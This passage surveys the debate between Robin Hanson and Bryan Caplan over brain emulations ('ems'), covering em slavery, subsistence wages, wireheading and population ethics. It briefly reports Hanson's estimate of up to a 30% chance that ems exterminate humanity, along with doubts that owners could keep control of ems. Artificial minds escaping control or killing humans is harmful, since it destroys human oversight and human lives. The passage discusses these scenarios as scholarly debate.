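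The last correction bears directly on ems because Robin Hanson lists better credit markets among the forces that discourage slavery. He had suggested that owners might have failed to convert slaves into debtors because credit markets worked badly, but Bradley Hansen pointed out that well-developed credit markets helped Southerners buy slaves. Lending to a planter differs from lending to a slave who wants to buy freedom, but good credit clearly doesn't end slavery by itself.

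If 0.3% of ems were slaves, the share Hanson gives for people today, a population of a trillion ems would include three billion slaves. Hanson also says that most people in slavery today are in forms of debt bondage. An em that owes money for its hardware and earns a subsistence wage could take a very long time to repay the debt. Whether it is a free debtor or a slave would then depend on whether it can change jobs.

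### Where pain would pay

When Caplan restated his position in July, he said that a large majority of ems would probably be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He argued that most people won't see ems as human, so the law won't treat them as human either. Humans would at first control which brains they copy and where the copies wake up, and self-interest would lead them to choose docile minds and threaten them with pain. Caplan expected little to change later, because ems bred for docility are unlikely to rebel.

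Hanson answered in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans will kill the people scanned, so either those people see ems as human and expect good treatment, or somebody kills them against their will. This is a good reply to the claim that ems will start out as slaves, but it concerns only what the first volunteers expect. They could be wrong, and once a copy exists, its owner no longer needs anyone to volunteer.

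Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, doubted that human owners could keep control of ems. An owner who checked on typical ems once a day would see them only once every three or four years of em time, like the owner of a sailing ship on the longest voyages a few centuries ago. Owners could put other ems in charge, but McCluskey expected em managers to feel empathy for em workers.

Later that month, Hanson tried to summarize Caplan's view in *My Caplan Turing Test*, and Caplan graded the attempt. Caplan agreed that modern slaves would earn their owners much more than they would as free workers, because the threat to quit so strongly affects who gets the money. He also said that owners want docile slaves because they don't have to spend resources torturing and scaring them. Hanson replied that docility would be so valuable only if rebellions were frequent and costly. He argued that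 both rebellion and extreme docility would put slaves at a disadvantage against free workers, since docile people are not especially creative and don't take much initiative.

John Hare, a reader of Caplan's post, had seen something similar. He once employed a man on work release from prison who dared not disagree with him, because any complaint would have sent the man back to his cell. The man did better work when Hare employed him again after his release.

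Hanson also argues that low em wages remove most profits from slave ownership. If ems earn little more than their upkeep, an owner gains little by taking the rest, and the cost of guarding them could easily use it up. This is a strong argument against enslaving ems to take their wages, but a much weaker one against the threats Caplan describes, which are supposed to make ems produce more. If pain raised output by 5%, firms that used it would drive out firms that didn't, and thinner profits would make this happen faster.

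Hanson's argument therefore assumes that pain makes people worse at complex work. The evidence favors him for jobs that need judgment and initiative. Caplan's argument holds only if the law leaves ems unprotected, and it is most convincing for short, uniform tasks whose results are easy to check. Hanson forecasts that spurs will do most em work, so the jobs where Caplan could be right may be a sizable share of the economy.

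### The Soho Forum debate

Hanson and Caplan debated the resolution "Robots will eventually dominate the world and eliminate human abilities to earn wages" in New York on October 17, 2016, at the Soho Forum (2016), a debate series. Hanson argued for it and Caplan against. By then the argument had turned to whether ems would be safe for humans. According to Skenazy, Hanson expected employers to copy the most brilliant workers, even if they turned out to be cutthroats. Caplan replied that humans had bred lovable dogs from fierce wolves and would choose ems in the same way.

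In his account of the evening, Caplan (2016) complained that Hanson had weakened the word "dominate" until it applied to tractors on a farm. He also reported that Hanson had admitted a 30% chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30%.

The ems in Hanson's book are less ruthless than those described in the debate. He expects them to be agreeable, conscientious workaholics who flatter their bosses more and criticize them less than people do now. But they can own property and pursue their own aims, which makes them more dangerous to humans than Caplan's slaves would be. Caplan could recommend the safer world, in which ems are slaves, because he thought they would feel nothing. The organizers polled the audience before and after the debate and found that equal numbers had switched to and away from Hanson's side.

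## Are em lives worth living at subsistence wages?

Even an em that isn't enslaved has to pay for the hardware it runs on, and Hanson expects it to earn little more than that costs. He thinks most ems would be glad to have such a life, though most people today would dread it. He also thinks trillions of such ems would make the world better.

### Why wages fall

Hanson told Gizmodo that you could train one em to be a good lawyer and then make a billion copies. A shortage of good lawyers would therefore end almost at once, whereas among humans it can last for years because each new lawyer takes about 25 years to raise and train. As long as an em lawyer earns more than it costs to run, somebody can profit by making another, and each new copy lowers the wage slightly.

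Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting hardware and utilities. He expects this by the time about 1,000 scanned humans are competing for jobs and engineers have found about 1,000 useful tweaks to em minds. Even an em earning two or three times its hardware cost wouldn't keep all of its wages, because Hanson expects its clan to take a share in return for having paid for its training and marketing.

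What matters to the em is how much it has left. In his own *Book Review*, Peter McCluskey asked whether ems would earn 1% more than subsistence or 50% more, and worried that short summaries of the book would hide the difference. Hanson replied that he should have been clearer, and guessed that 10% would be typical. Suppose an em earns its pay by working 12 hours a day. It could use the surplus to work less, or save it toward a year without work:

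| Pay above subsistence | Extra time off per day | Years of work needed to save for one year off |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 minutes | 100 |
| 10% | 65 minutes | 10 |
| 50% | 4 hours | 2 |

The em could work an ordinary eight-hour day at 50%, but at 1% it could work for a century and still have only enough savings to last a year if it lost its job.

Hanson later tried to derive the surplus in *Boost For Being Best*, an Overcoming Bias post containing a draft passage for the paperback. If talent follows a bell curve, the best of 10 billion people is about 0.15 standard deviations ahead of the second best. Judging by how wages vary today, that makes the best worker a little over 3% more productive. The best clan can therefore charge about 3% more than its nearest rival, or work 3% less for the same pay. Hanson assumes that people get the most done in a 70-hour week, so each member gains 20 minutes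 of leisure a day. If the gap is instead 10%, the typical gap in wealth between the world's richest people, each member gains about an hour. He treats these figures as typical because almost all ems belong to the best clan in their line of work.

In the comments on Overcoming Bias, one reader asked why a clan would spend its surplus on leisure for its workers. Hanson replied that he had calculated only what the clan could afford. Another reader thought there would be no surplus, because an em about to lose its hardware would accept any wage that kept it running. Copies would then undercut one another until they judged their lives "only slightly better than suicide". Hanson answered that clan contracts would forbid such low bids, and that clans without these contracts would go bankrupt because they couldn't recover the cost of training. The reader still wanted to know why an em would keep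 a contract that required it to die. Hanson's answer explains how wages could stay above the cost of hardware, but extra pay that goes to repaying the cost of training doesn't make the worker better off.

### Poverty without hunger

An em with no savings could still enjoy its life. Poverty hurts humans largely because they have to pay for food, heating and medicine, which ems don't need. In a passage in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson writes that ems in virtual reality will "never experience hunger, disease, or intense pain". He also expects most of their jobs to be at least a modest mental challenge, because machines will do the dull work. Since most ems are poor, being poor won't carry the low status it does in a rich country.

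Hanson expects ems to spend their leisure in virtual worlds of spectacular comfort and beauty. In a discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he wrote that having a low wage "is just not like being a slave". When someone objected that ems who cared about luxury would lose out to ems who cared only about their jobs, Hanson agreed that the surroundings must not distract ems too much, but said this was quite consistent with luxury.

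Hanson is probably right that an em's surroundings would be pleasant, because making its office ugly would save almost nothing. Time off is harder to afford, since an hour on a virtual beach takes as much hardware as an hour of work at the same speed and earns nothing. Hanson also thinks it would usually cost too much to fill virtual worlds with intelligent artificial characters, so an em that wants someone to talk to needs another em with time off. At work, he expects ems to be punished more for poor performance than people are now, and teams pushed to their limits to swear and insult each other.

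Scott Alexander worked out how an employer could give ems vacations at little cost. One em goes on vacation every day. Each morning the employer makes a thousand copies of it, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant vacation and starts work in an excellent mood. If surveyed, these ems would rate their lives very positively, even though 99.9% of all the days lived were working days.

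Hanson also tells readers who find subsistence wages frightening that almost all animals, and almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, lived at subsistence level, and that a billion people still do. Caplan asked on Econlib whether it would comfort middle-class American parents to hear this about their own child, and thought it would make them feel worse. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that calling something "worth remembering" is not the same as saying "don't worry". Caplan, unconvinced, accused Hanson on Econlib (2016) of portraying the em world favorably and then claiming only to describe it whenever someone challenged him.

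### Counting lives worth living

Hanson evaluates the em world near the end of the book, in the chapter *Choices*. He begins with a study of how people judge possible societies in 2050. The people surveyed cared most about how honest, warm and caring future people would be, and hardly at all about pleasure, poverty, freedom or disease. Hanson thinks ems do well by this standard. But he suspects people give such answers partly to show they respect moral norms. If so, the answers are weak evidence of whether an em has a good life.

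He then applies a utilitarian standard, which is how many creatures find their lives worth living. His chapter summary says that ems do well by this standard too, "as productive people are happier". Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Employers copy the most productive people.
2. Productive people tend to be happier than others, and their copies will be too.
3. Ems avoid hunger, sickness and much else that has made poor people miserable.
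4. So most ems will find their lives worth living.
5. There will be trillions of ems.
6. Other things equal, a world is better if more creatures in it find their lives worth living.
7. So the em world is, in this respect, much better than a world without ems.

Productivity and happiness might not be linked in an em economy. Productive people today usually earn more than their neighbors and get more admiration, and both probably add to their happiness. Hanson expects ems to be about as elite as billionaires and Olympic gold medalists, but an em with a champion's ability would earn subsistence wages among trillions of others just as able. It wouldn't gain or lose happiness by comparing its income with theirs. Temperament is a better reason for optimism, because Hanson expects employers to favor people who aren't neurotic, and a copy would inherit a calm disposition whatever it earned.

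Even if most ems are happy, the argument still depends on its sixth step, which adds up lives. If 8 billion humans with a welfare of 8 each, on a scale where anything above 0 is worth living, were joined by a trillion ems with a welfare of 2, total welfare would rise from 64 billion to about 2.06 trillion, while the average would fall from 8 to just over 2. The world would be 32 times better judged by total welfare but much worse judged by the average. Hanson's own standard is cruder than either, because he counts every life worth living equally, whether its welfare is 2 or 8.

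Parfit gave the best-known objection to judging populations by their total welfare. However wonderful the lives of ten billion people might be, some vastly larger population whose lives are barely worth living would count as better because its total is higher. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Hanson can reply that he expects ems to be happier than that, but he sets a low bar for a life worth living. Goodreads' *The Age of Em Quotes* includes his remark that "lives of quiet desperation can still be worth living".

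An em deciding whether to copy itself might care about its copies' average welfare instead. *For The People Who Are Still Alive*, an essay on LessWrong, expresses no desire for more copies of oneself, only for as many as possible of the existing ones to be having fun. An em with this preference would refuse to make copies whose lives would be worse than its own. In Hanson's economy its clan would stay small, and the clans of ems who wanted more copies would outnumber it.

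Other philosophers hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. If an em is never made, nobody has missed out. On this view, a trillion happy ems are no reason to create the em world, and what counts is how it affects people who will exist anyway. Many who hold this view also think it is wrong to create someone who will be miserable. For them, even a small share of miserable ems would count against the em world, and the happy ones wouldn't make up for it.

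Hanson rejects this view. When a commenter on *Superintelligence 18* called for universal abundance, Hanson replied that abundance requires strict limits on population, which he saw as giving plenty to people who already exist and imposing the worst possible poverty "for the not-yet-existing". But someone who never exists isn't poor, and Hanson's remark will persuade only readers who already think it is a loss when a possible person is never created.

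The same disagreement affects charity. McCluskey thought Hanson seemed wrong to suggest that ems might deserve charity more than today's poor, since most ems would be comfortable. He took more seriously the argument that a donation could pay for many additional happy ems. A donor who accepted that argument would create new people instead of helping those now in need.

### Leisure, love and the reward switch

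Alexander accepts much of Hanson's argument. In his *Book Review*, he says it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to people who are really happy working 18 hours a day. But he adds that *Brave New World* also has ample food and full employment, and that he would defend his own values even if they are "provincial and arbitrary". Nikola Danaylov, who interviewed Hanson in October 2016, made a similar complaint, calling the book an "efficiency utopia" in which ems live to work.

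Alexander also doubts that the workers will stay recognizably human. Hanson writes that many of the most productive ems might accept a tweak that greatly reduces their desire for sex and romance. Alexander, a psychiatrist, says he could do much of this today with a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil. He expects employers to move on to stimulants that keep an em's mind from drifting, and then to wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centers. A boss who controlled this stimulation could make an em want nothing except to finish its current task.

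Alexander compares the result to the "Ascended Economy", his name for a future he finds in the writings of the philosopher Nick Land. In this future, companies run by algorithms trade only with each other, and nobody is left to enjoy what they make. He sees almost no interesting difference between that economy and one full of heavily tweaked ems, and he isn't sure what it would mean for such ems to be conscious.

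Hanson replied in his Overcoming Bias post *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander underrates how useful ordinary human behavior is. He argued that breaks make people more productive, apparently even when they don't lack motivation, and that a wandering mind can notice hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who attend only to their immediate task often lose out to those who build relationships, which love and sex help people do. He added that most of the people we celebrate are workaholics, and that Alexander himself writes frequent long essays while holding a demanding job. He said there would be demand in an em economy for many copies of Alexander, "pretty much just as he is".

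Hanson's choice of Alexander as an example is odd. Alexander writes essays in his free time on whatever interests him, and an em with 20 spare minutes a day couldn't do that. Ems are also less sure of getting breaks than Hanson suggests, because a one-hour spur can end before taking one. And if love survives because it helps people work together, employers will keep only as much of it as is profitable.

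Hanson's stronger argument is that the brain is complex. As long as nobody understands how its parts work together, an engineer who tries to remove daydreaming may damage something the employer needs. Hanson therefore thinks ems probably won't lose any major human capacity completely, though they may have less interest in art, sex or parenting. This protection would weaken as engineers learned more. A reader of his reply pointed out that an em doing the same work with 10% less processing power could take over a whole industry. That saving is about as large as the whole surplus Hanson considers typical, so companies would pay a lot to find it. Hanson says he isn't trying to offer "any long term assurances".

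According to the reading guide, Bostrom warns in *Superintelligence* (2014) that artificial minds might hand over more and more of their thinking to outside services, and might eventually stop being conscious if consciousness didn't help them earn a living. Earth could then have an advanced civilization with no conscious beings to benefit from it.

Wireheading is a harder case for anyone who relies on the utilitarian count. Wireheaded ems would be conscious and might feel wonderful, so the count would be higher than ever even if they had lost everything else Alexander values. Anyone who thinks this future would be terrible can't be judging it by happiness alone.

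### Minds that want to live

Competition could also produce ems that are unhappy but still want to live. Hanson predicted in his 1994 article that most copied minds would come to value life "even when life is hard or short". People who agree to be copied on poor terms will have more copies than people who refuse. This favors minds that want to go on living, whether or not they enjoy it.

An animal can want something more without enjoying it more. In 2003 the neuroscientists Susana Peciña, Kent Berridge and their colleagues studied mice with a mutation that raised their dopamine levels. The mice ran faster than normal ones toward a sweet reward, but their faces showed no more pleasure when they tasted it. An em might likewise want to go on living without enjoying its life. Even if ems had a right to suicide and few used it, that would be little evidence that their lives were worth living,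 because the minds most likely to use that right would leave the fewest copies.

When a critic pressed this objection on LessWrong, Hanson answered that the critic seemed to think most animals and most humans in history had lives not worth living. The critic said he would have preferred those lives to be better rather than more numerous. Hanson's comparison isn't decisive. Most wild animals die soon after birth, and it is not absurd to doubt that their lives are worth living. One can also think that medieval peasants were glad to be alive without wanting a trillion more people to live as they did.

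In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson argued that if a large share of people would accept copies that earn low wages, employers don't need to search for unusually desperate people. They can choose the most productive of the ordinary people who are willing. Competition would then favor happy ems if they do better work.

Bostrom's chapter leaves this question open. He expects employers to select people who like work, and notes that ems would escape some present sources of unhappiness, such as injury. But nobody knows whether minds work hardest when they are happy. Bostrom also warns that good things that evolved in the past may not survive in new conditions. Hanson's evidence suggests that productive people tend to be happy, but it comes from workers who mostly have free time, money and the option to quit.

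### Two, five and 4.9

Hanson's ratings of whole futures (2 without AI, 5 with ems, 4.9 if biological humans then die out) also depend on adding up lives. On Econlib (2016), Caplan asked him to rate three things from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): Earth as it is now, the Age of Em, and an Age of Em that ends in human extinction within a year. Hanson thought the last question called for a judgment on the entire future, so he answered all three that way. The 5 therefore includes whatever comes after ems and doesn't measure how good he thinks an em's life is.

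Caplan wrote on Econlib that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that even an infinite population of ems would not make up for it. He was sure Hanson would be horrified to see robots kill everyone he knows, and couldn't understand why Hanson felt no need to reconcile that horror with his optimism about the distant future.

Hanson's reply that 0.1 of a huge total is a huge harm shows that he isn't indifferent to the harm, but it doesn't change his ranking. A future in which all biological humans die within a year of the first ems still scores more than twice as high as one in which humanity lives out its natural span without AI. On a person-affecting view, this is close to backwards, because billions of people would lose decades of life each, and most of the ems who benefited would otherwise never have existed. Peter Gerdes suggested in the comments that ems could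 later restore the human species by assembling a genome in synthetic egg and sperm cells, but this would not bring back the people who had died.

Once ems exist, even someone who gives no weight to possible people has to consider the ems' interests. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that mass-produced digital minds could have stronger claims to resources than any human, because together they might benefit much more from those resources. Alexander imagines rich humans in the em era spending as much on a cheeseburger as it would cost to support thousands of ems in luxury for life. A utilitarian who welcomed the ems because there were so many of them would have trouble justifying spending the money on the cheeseburger instead of on them.
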